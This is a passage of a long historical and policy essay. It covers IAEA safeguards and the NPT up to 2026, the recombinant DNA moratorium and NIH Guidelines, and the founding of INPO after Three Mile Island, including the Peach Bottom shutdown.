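The IAEA is much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority would have been. It has no monopoly on uranium mining, enrichment or weapons research. Governments and companies own the dangerous plants, and the agency sends inspectors to check what they do with the material. The consultants of 1946 had rejected a similar arrangement as inadequate. Röhrlich observes that the rules that emerged were the ones states would accept, not the most foolproof ones available. The agency could probably exist only because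 it asked little of the great powers.

At first the IAEA's safeguards, its checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, covered only particular plants and shipments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly extended them. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they were to share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. According to *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, an agency release reprinted by Energy Jobline, 182 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024. The IAEA reports that the five nuclear powers submit only selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items.

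### How safeguards work

Safeguards start with keeping records of nuclear material. A fuel plant that works with highly enriched uranium, the kind that could be used in a bomb, might check its records against its stock once a year.

| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Declared stock on 1 January | 200 |
| Receipts during the year | + 60 |
| Shipments during the year | − 45 |
| Stock that should be there on 31 December | 215 |
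| Stock that inspectors measure | 214 |
| Unexplained difference | 1 |

Inspectors check receipts and shipments against the records of the plants that sent or received the material. They count containers, weigh some and take samples. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has opened a store between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

A kilogram can go missing from a plant's records without theft, because powder sticks to the insides of pipes and no scale is perfect. A loss that size is unremarkable if the plant's measurements are normally accurate to within two kilograms, but somebody has to explain it if they are accurate to within fifty grams. The IAEA judges losses against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA (2025) aims to detect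 the loss of that much within a month. Large plants are harder to check because, with a hundred times as much uranium and equally good scales, an ordinary error of one kilogram could become a hundred, enough for several bombs.

Accounting also covers only the material that a government declares. To look for anything hidden, the agency relies on an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that for 2025 the agency drew its strongest conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 states. It was still evaluating another 63 states with the protocol in force.

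### How much the alarm of 1945–46 caused

The alarm led directly to the federation, the *Bulletin* and civilian control of the American programme. The case that it also led to the IAEA and the treaty is much weaker. The agency was founded eleven years after the failed plan, and the treaty took effect twenty-four years after it. The Soviet bomb, hydrogen bombs, radioactive fallout from tests in the Pacific, the Cuban missile crisis and China's first nuclear test all came in between, and each gave governments new reasons to act. Röhrlich argues that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since several people prominent in the early nuclear age thought it impossible to stop.

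Governments tried to create an agency through the UN Atomic Energy Commission while the original alarm was fresh, and failed, which suggests that alarm alone was not enough. By 1953 the American government also wanted to lead the world in civilian nuclear technology, and an agency that offered help as well as inspection suited that purpose.

The alarm probably supplied the consultants' principle that control has to follow the material, on which safeguards also rest. Kingdon would call the years in between "softening", since the surviving proposal had lost most of the features that governments found intolerable. But later officials faced the same physics and could have reached a similar idea independently, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the agency descends from the 1946 plan.

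It is also hard to tell whether the treaty has reduced the danger. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than have the industry to build them. Inspections may have helped, but so may American promises to defend allies, the cost of a weapons programme and fear of how neighbours would react.

### The agency and the treaty in 2026

The IAEA has proved very durable and is still very active. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) report in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that about 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year and cover about 180 countries.

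The IAEA is short of money. The United States and China together owe 45% of its annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it could fund operations only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA*. More than half of the members had not yet paid.

Iran is the more serious problem, because the agency can no longer determine how much of the country's enriched uranium remains, in what form or where. Inspectors had to stop work when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks nine days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts Iran's stock on 13 June at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. That is about ten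 significant quantities. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, agreed in September on a procedure for resuming inspections, and cancelled that agreement in November. A second round of American and Israeli attacks began in February 2026.

By November the agency still didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. An inspectorate that owns nothing and commands no force depends on the host country for access, and an attack on that country can end that access.

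The same dispute kept the treaty's review conference from agreeing on a document by the time it ended in New York on 22 May 2026. It was the third such failure in a row. Delegates had reduced the passage on Iran to one paragraph, including a line that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on keeping the reference. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

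Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), published in the *Bulletin*, blames the conference's failure on a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. Iran seems to have been the immediate obstacle, since the United States had been ready to accept the last draft. But according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators had already removed or weakened much of that draft, including passages on the urgency of disarmament, on promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and on a successor to the last US–Soviet-style limits on long-range weapons. Even with Iran's consent, the conference would have produced a document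 that placed few demands on the countries with the most warheads.

The failure changed nobody's legal obligations. The treaty still has 191 parties, who will next review it in 2031.

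## A research pause that became a condition of public funding: recombinant DNA

The molecular biologists who raised the alarm over gene splicing in 1974 needed far less from governments than the atomic scientists had. They wanted to postpone some of their own experiments until someone had worked out how to do them safely. Federal agencies, above all the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded most such work in the United States, and the NIH could attach rules to its grants without a treaty or a new law.

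### The technique and the feared accident

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, often from species that cannot interbreed. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the usual method. A biologist takes a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome, and opens it with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The biologist then cuts DNA from another species, such as a frog, into fragments with matching "sticky" ends. Some fragments attach to the opened rings, and a second enzyme seals the joints. Back inside a bacterium, the ring multiplies along with the frog DNA it carries.

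The bacterium was usually a strain of E. coli called K12, which grows poorly outside the laboratory. But other strains of E. coli live in the human gut, and bacteria can pass plasmids to one another.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One idea was to put its DNA into E. coli. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. People feared that a technician might swallow some of the bacteria, which was easy to do when people still drew up liquids by mouth through a glass tube. The bacteria would soon die, but they might first pass the viral DNA to bacteria already living in the technician's gut. Those could spread to other people, and years later the viral genes could cause cancers that nobody would be able to trace.

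Every step in this chain was uncertain. Millions of people had already received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine, with no sign of extra cancers, but nobody knew what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the experiment.

New enzymes soon made splicing much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a scientific meeting how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked that other scientists were by then requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given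 up.

### The letter and the meeting

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

1. Building plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
2. Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

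The committee asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, a much larger class of work on which its members disagreed. It also wanted the NIH to appoint an advisory committee and hoped for an international meeting early in 1975. The members admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any experimental data existed.

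The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. It was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and the halt lasted only seven months. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) adds that at least one supplier sold its restriction enzymes on the understanding that buyers would not use them for the deferred work. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments.

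The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The biologists quarrelled for three days. One working group proposed six classes of hazard with elaborate precautions, while another thought existing rules for tumour viruses would be enough for nearly everything. Berg later recalled that the turning point came when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match, so that nobody had to approve or condemn the whole field. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, made the other useful suggestion, to breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

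The lawyers also helped, mostly by frightening the participants. On the third evening they explained that an injured technician or neighbour might sue, and that the Department of Labor might regulate laboratories as workplaces. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to write their own rules. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants passed it at lunchtime the next day with four or five votes against, including those of Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

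*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June, ended the pause for most work. It set out four levels of risk, from minimal, which called for laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, to high, which called for airlocks, showers and filtered air. A few experiments still had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins. The organisers wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more about the risks.

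The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal and a body able to act on it were ready while attention was high. Detailed rules took another sixteen months. Many biologists thought the committee's first full draft, in the summer of 1975, was weaker than the Asilomar statement, and 48 of them signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of the NIH in July 1975, then held a public hearing on it. On 23 June 1976, the NIH announced that the Guidelines would apply from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

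### How the 1976 rules worked

The Guidelines banned the experiments that the Asilomar conference had deferred. They also barred scientists from releasing altered organisms outdoors, making plant diseases worse, or giving microbes a drug resistance that might ruin a treatment. For all other experiments, scientists had to combine physical containment, which kept organisms in the room, with biological containment, which meant that any organisms that got out would probably die.

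| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and air pressure below that of the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | Ordinary E. coli K12 with well-known plasmids or bacterial viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened version that laboratory tests had shown almost never to survive elsewhere, for example because it needed unusual nutrients or because bile killed it |
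| EK3 | An EK2 version that had also passed tests in animals, including people or other primates |

Suppose a biologist in 1977 wants to study the gene for the main protein in egg white. The experiment isn't on the banned list, because hens are harmless and the cultures are small. The required containment depends on how much the biologist knows about the DNA.

| Stage | Containment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
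| Cut up all of a hen's DNA and put the fragments into bacteria, a "shotgun" experiment | P3 and EK2 | Nobody knows what most of the fragments do, and some might contain a hidden virus |
| Start instead with a fragment that is at least 99% pure and contains no harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 | The biologist has far fewer unknown genes to handle, and may relax one barrier by one step |
| Pick out the bacteria that carry the egg-white gene and show that they contain no harmful genes | P2 and EK1 | The material is now familiar, but hens and E. coli don't exchange genes in nature, so P1 is still too low |

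With monkey DNA, the first stage would have required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because a virus hidden in monkey DNA is more likely to infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the biologist would have needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories. Fish DNA required only P2 and EK2. All these grades were informed guesses, and Singer calls both the hazards and the estimates of them "conjectural and speculative".

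The biologist also had to estimate the hazard in the grant application, train the staff and report accidents. The university's biohazard committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committees, certified that the laboratory was adequate. The NIH's scientific reviewers checked the hazard estimate when they judged the application and could refer disagreements to the advisory committee.

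This arrangement put most of the work on universities. Peterson points out that the NIH had no legal authority to regulate anybody and too few staff to check laboratories itself. But it could withdraw funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without permission to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, describes the case in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. An NIH inquiry found that Cline had broken the Guidelines and the rules on human experiments. The penalties affected his existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

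### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard University's plan for a P3 laboratory brought the dispute to the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings, and the council asked for a halt to P3 and P4 work while a citizens' board studied the matter. Peterson describes a board of seven residents, a doctor and the city's health commissioner. After months of testimony, the board accepted that the research could go ahead under extra precautions. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that added containment requirements and health monitoring to the NIH rules.

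The Cambridge board reached a position close to that of the NIH, although many scientists had feared that laypeople would panic. Most of the other cities that passed ordinances also built on the Guidelines. Unlike the NIH, a city could also bind private companies.

Members of Congress tried to close that gap nationwide. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to extend the NIH rules through the health department. None of the bills of 1977–78 became law. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreements in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists who wanted the NIH to stay in charge. New evidence also weakened the case for a law, and in September 1977 Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill.

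As a partial substitute, Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products of gene splicing only if their makers had followed the Guidelines. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly also sent the advisory committee their plans for large-scale production, although no law required them to.

### Why the rules loosened

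At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that gene splicing was very unlikely to turn E. coli K12 into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists tested the risk more directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into E. coli and giving the bacteria to mice. The rules required a P4 laboratory for this experiment, which made it harder to find out whether such strict rules were necessary. In results published in 1979, mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. Some injected preparations did cause infections, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

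The NIH first relaxed the Guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. It made more changes in 1980 and then in quick succession, allowing more kinds of experiment and lowering the containment level required for others. Walters writes that by about 1982 local institutions had taken over what little oversight was left.

There is a good case that the relaxation of the Guidelines reflected learning from evidence. It came after the Falmouth meeting, and several industrialised countries eased their rules at about the same time. Peterson reports that laboratories worked under the Guidelines without any known escapes. Scientists had also objected when the 1975 draft seemed too weak, which is hard to explain if they only wanted fewer rules.

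The timing also gives sceptics some support. The first major relaxation came before the NIH published the polyoma results, so it relied heavily on expert judgement, and many of the experts wanted to do the experiments. In 1976 a colleague had warned Fredrickson that scientists were "close to mutiny" over the wait for the Guidelines. By 1980 companies wanted to make drugs with the technique, universities were patenting it, and each country had reason to worry about falling behind the others. That competition could also explain why countries relaxed their rules at around the same time. In 1980–81 some Asilomar organisers backed proposals to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee and relaxed the rules further.

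Evidence probably determined the direction of the changes, and pressure probably explains some of their speed. But much of that evidence was old. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists had already presented experiments suggesting that K12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Most of the gene splicers had trained as biochemists and knew little about infectious disease, so the original alarm may have come partly from having too few specialists in that field. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed research by two or three years at most, and thinks the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 1975.

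### What critics objected to

On the third day of the Asilomar conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, which argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate their own field. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Peterson records that the organisers had invited a senior member of the group, Jonathan Beckwith, who could not come, and then turned down the junior colleague he suggested.

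Fredrickson agreed that the public had to be involved, and his advisers at the February 1976 hearing included ethicists, a judge and two college students. From 1979 the advisory committee had 25 members, a third of them non-scientists. But these non-scientists joined after the scientists had defined the problem. They could debate how strong the containment should be, though hardly anyone asked them whether the research should happen, who would profit from it, or whether people should alter human genes.

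In Peterson's account, the leading researchers had a practical reason not to debate every use of the technology. They thought such a debate would delay the safety rules and lead Congress to impose cruder ones. That seems right for 1975, when they had three and a half days and could barely agree on gloves and air filters. It is a weaker excuse for avoiding the wider debate in the years that followed.

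David Baltimore, one of the organisers, also told participants at the start of the conference not to discuss biological weapons. Worry about these weapons had eased because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban them. But the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme and went on to use genetic engineering in it. Safety rules for American grantees could not have prevented that, but excluding the subject kept the people who best understood the technique from discussing its most dangerous use.

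Another objection was that the NIH both paid for the research and policed it, a milder version of the conflict inside the old Atomic Energy Commission. Walters accepts that separate agencies would be better in theory. He thinks the arrangement worked because researchers feared losing their grants, the committee met in public, and its membership came to represent a wide range of opinion. He is defending a body on which he served, but the Cline case supports his point about grants. That point does not apply to companies, which had no grants to lose.

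### From gene therapy to the reform of 2025–26

Gene therapy, the attempt to treat disease by giving patients new genes, gave the advisory committee another job. From the mid-1980s it reviewed proposed trials one by one in public, while the FDA conducted its own reviews in private. In July 1996 the NIH proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval to the FDA, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). After protests, NIH (1996) proposed instead to keep it as a forum for discussion and reduce it from 25 members to 15. In 2019, 44 years after the committee first met, the agency ended its role in reviewing individual trials and replaced the committee with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which has a broader remit to advise on new biotechnology.

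In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They discussed biological weapons, which the first conference had set aside, as well as artificial intelligence and synthetic cells. The meeting produced recommendations but had no power over funding. No government committee was waiting to turn those recommendations into rules the next day, as one had been for the scientists' statement in 1975.

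US rules did begin to change that year, through the government. From June 2025 institutions had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, as the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) explains. In September the NIH began a full review, and in August 2026 it proposed to replace the Guidelines altogether. NIH (2026) sets out the main differences:

| | Guidelines in force | Draft policy |
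|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, including in plants | All research with hazards to human health, including natural germs and toxins; modified plants drop out |
| Low-risk experiments | No delegated review | One or a few committee members may approve certain kinds |
| Lowering containment | Needs NIH approval | The local committee decides for less dangerous germs; the NIH decides first requests for the most dangerous |
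| Accident reports | The public can request reports sent to the NIH | Institutions post every report online, including minor ones that stay with the institution |

The wider coverage corrects an inconsistency that dates from 1974. The existing Guidelines cover a harmless bacterium with a spliced gene but may not cover a natural germ that causes disease. The original alarm was about a technique, and the rules continued to focus on it long after the evidence suggested that the organism mattered more. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gives institutions six months after the final text is issued before it takes effect, so the existing Guidelines will apply into 2027.

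NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a separate policy of July 2026 that goes further, barring all federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means experiments that could make a germ more harmful or more contagious. Projects the NIH had already flagged were to stay suspended until agencies had set up an independent review board, due in late October, and issued guidance, due in late November. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it less clear what they may do. The Asilomar deferrals named particular experiments and ended when safer methods arrived, but a ban with unclear limits will be harder to revise that way.

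The penalty under both policies is still the loss of federal money. The draft biosafety rules would cover all biomedical research at any institution that receives NIH funds, even work paid for by others, but a company that takes no NIH money could only be encouraged to comply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies the same gap in new federal rules on checking orders for synthetic DNA, and calls on Congress to extend the rules to everyone.

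## Inspection by the industry itself: Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The NIH's rules on gene splicing depended on researchers wanting federal grants. American nuclear utilities instead answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close their plants. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. Less than a year later, the utilities founded and paid for a second inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a nuclear plant is still a member.

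### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room had gone out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the system held too much water, so the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

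Little radiation escaped, but for days nobody could say how much worse the accident might get. On the evening of 30 March the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, began to fear that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel would collect enough oxygen to burn or explode. Walker's history, *Three Mile Island*, describes Hendrie's staff telephoning laboratories and contractors and getting conflicting estimates. State officials meanwhile tried to extend a five-mile evacuation plan to twenty miles, an area with more than 600,000 people, thirteen hospitals and a prison. The fear of an explosion turned out to be based on a mistake about the chemistry.

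President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported at the end of October. The commission accepted that equipment had failed, but concluded that the operators would have prevented serious damage if they had left the emergency cooling running. Their training had not prepared them for a leak of this kind, and more than a hundred alarms went off in a badly designed control room. The commission also blamed the plant's managers, and it faulted the NRC for treating compliance with its regulations as proof of safety.

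A milder version of the accident had happened in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and somebody noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

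| What the commission recommended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replace the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator under the president | Rejected, though a 1980 reorganisation gave the chairman more power |
| Have the industry set and police its own standards of excellence | Adopted, through INPO |
| Train operators at accredited institutions and test them on simulators | Adopted in another form: utilities kept their own programmes, and INPO accredits them |
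| Collect and study operating experience from all plants | Adopted by both the NRC and INPO |
| Improve control rooms | Adopted slowly |
| Approve emergency plans before a plant may operate | Adopted in 1980, for an area of about ten miles around each plant |
| Build new plants far from large populations | Hardly tested, because companies stopped ordering plants |
| Stock potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine | Left largely to the states; the NRC began offering them supplies only after the attacks of September 2001 |

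The proposal for a single administrator met resistance the day after the report came out. In the joint hearing recorded in the U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), Senator Gary Hart worried that it would lose the variety of views a five-member body offered. Representative Jonathan Bingham thought the problem was the NRC's staff, many of whom had come from the old Atomic Energy Commission. A five-member commission still runs the agency.

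The NRC changed a good deal in other areas. It put resident inspectors at every plant, ordered a long list of modifications and opened an office to study operating experience. It also funded a centre that did similar work from 1981, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. Some of the modifications took a decade. In April 1989, control-room improvements were still outstanding at one Pennsylvania plant, according to an NRC status list filed with a letter from the agency's head of enforcement (Lieberman, 1989).

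### Why the utilities agreed to inspect one another

In *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, Selby, who then ran a Michigan utility, gave an insider's account of INPO's founding in late 1979. He said nuclear power was on trial, "probably for its life". In April, eight senior utility executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response. They commissioned a technical inquiry, which found about two dozen contributing factors and concluded that a small change in almost any one of them would have prevented the damage. Another industry committee, worried about how utilities chose and trained operators, proposed a permanent institute. INPO opened in Atlanta that December. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

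The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that utilities cooperated after Three Mile Island because each company's future depended on how well the worst-run plant in the country performed. After another meltdown, voters, investors and regulators would not distinguish between a careful utility and a careless one.

The industry needed an inspectorate as well as good intentions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose better training would cost a utility $10 million a year and reduce its annual chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand. If an accident would cost the company $3 billion, the training saves it an average of $3 million a year, and a manager who counts only the company's own losses will refuse to pay. But if the same accident would also close plants across the country and cost the other utilities $50 billion, the training is worth $53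 million a year to the industry. The other utilities therefore had good reason to push the reluctant one to spend the money, but they had no means of doing so until they created an inspectorate.

They also feared what Congress might do. At the October hearing Representative Morris Udall, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said he had moved from opposing a moratorium on new construction permits towards tentative support for a conditional one. The industry had a better chance of avoiding a moratorium if it could show that it was reforming itself. Fear for its reputation and fear of Congress both gave it reason to do so, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

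Nobody seems to have had a plan for INPO ready before the accident. This fits poorly with Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which solutions exist before the window opens. The utilities could probably manage without a ready plan because they needed only their own consent. They could start drafting in the spring and hire staff by the winter, whereas the scientists of 1945 had to persuade Congress and then Stalin.

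### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO cannot fine anybody or close a reactor. It relies on a series of steps, each of which brings in people whose opinion or money matters more to the utility:

1. Inspection. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits the plant and watches operators, mechanics and managers at work. It compares what it sees with standards that go beyond the legal minimum.
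2. The exit meeting. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, so that plant managers can't soften them on the way up.
3. The grade. INPO gives the plant a confidential score from 1, the best, to 5.
4. Comparison. Every chief executive attends an annual conference, where INPO's president has shown them one another's grades by name. Executives who would shrug off a regulator's complaint find it harder to sit among their peers at the bottom of the list.
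5. Insurance. A poor grade can raise a plant's premium or reduce its coverage.
6. Escalation. If the chief executive does nothing, INPO goes to the company's board.

Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, adds in the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that this pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. The pressure took time to develop. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it. The insurance link was planned from the start. Selby expected the industry's new insurance scheme to accept only INPO members, which would make it very hard to stay out of a nominally voluntary body.

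The NRC's power to order a reactor to shut down backs all of these steps. It has used this power sparingly and not very predictably. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted five operating plants that the NRC had shut down over 25 years and noted that the NRC had let others with similar problems keep running.

The NRC also relies directly on INPO in one area, the training of plant staff. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, describes the arrangement. Utilities must renew the accreditation of their training programmes every six years before a panel of five, three of whom come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks each year that the process satisfies its own training rule.

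### Peach Bottom, 1984–1989

Rees used the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, to show how this pressure works on a company that resists it. Zack Pate, by then INPO's president, set out the history in a confidential letter to a member of the company's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded a copy to the NRC.

INPO's evaluators saw clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett. They came back a year later, ahead of the normal schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the next exit meeting that he sent a special letter about it. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the rods that control the reactor's power, he travelled to Philadelphia to see Austin and Everett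 privately. The NRC was giving much the same message, and its chairman met Everett that November.

The evaluators saw some improvement in October 1986 and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Interviews by the company's own investigators suggested that almost every control-room operator had slept or stopped paying attention at some point. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. NRC (1988) testimony to Congress confirmed that shift supervisors and operations department managers had known.

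Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional, reported to the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty, after complaints to management had achieved nothing. INPO had not discovered the sleeping, although it had spent more than two years describing the conditions that made such behaviour likely, including weak supervision and managers who avoided confrontation. It had also raised the plant's grade during a period when operators were probably already sleeping on night shifts. INPO arranged its evaluations in advance, which made them a poor way to find out what operators did at night.

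After the shutdown INPO pressed harder. At the company's request it assembled five industry advisers to help with the recovery, and in August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that changes at the plant were unlikely to last without changes at headquarters. In September INPO evaluated the plant and gave it another 5. At the exit meeting Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December one of the industry advisers asked the company to open its internal investigation to INPO and the other advisers. The company refused to let INPO see it until Pate insisted, in a long telephone call, that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

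Pate asked Everett to send his January letter to those with power over the company: the other utilities that owned shares of Peach Bottom, senior NRC officials, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, which had required access to INPO's evaluations since 1984. Pate wrote that the plant's staff had lost their jobs while "no one in the corporate organization" appeared to have been held accountable. Both Everett and Austin left before the end of the year.

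The plant restarted in 1989, after the company had retrained its operators and replaced the high-backed control-room chairs with less comfortable ones. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

The case only partly supports Rees's argument about pressure from peers. INPO's private warnings had failed for more than two years, and the top executives left only after a federal order had made the plant an expensive embarrassment. INPO contributed by keeping the board from blaming everything on the operators. The NRC also rejected that excuse, but it had less authority than INPO to tell the board that its executives compared badly with those of other utilities.

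### Better performance and its possible causes

American reactors became more reliable and, by most available measures, safer. The standard measure of reliability is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A scram is a sudden shutdown of the reactor. The figures for recent decades come from an NRC staff paper, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026).

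| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor, typical plant | 63% in the 1980s | 91% in 2011 | Wallace |
| Automatic scrams per plant per year | 7 in the 1980s | 0 in 2011 | Wallace |
| Radiation exposure | Within legal limits in the 1980s | One-sixth of that level in 2011 | Wallace |
| Scrams per year, all plants | Average for 2000–04 | About half as many since 2020 | King |
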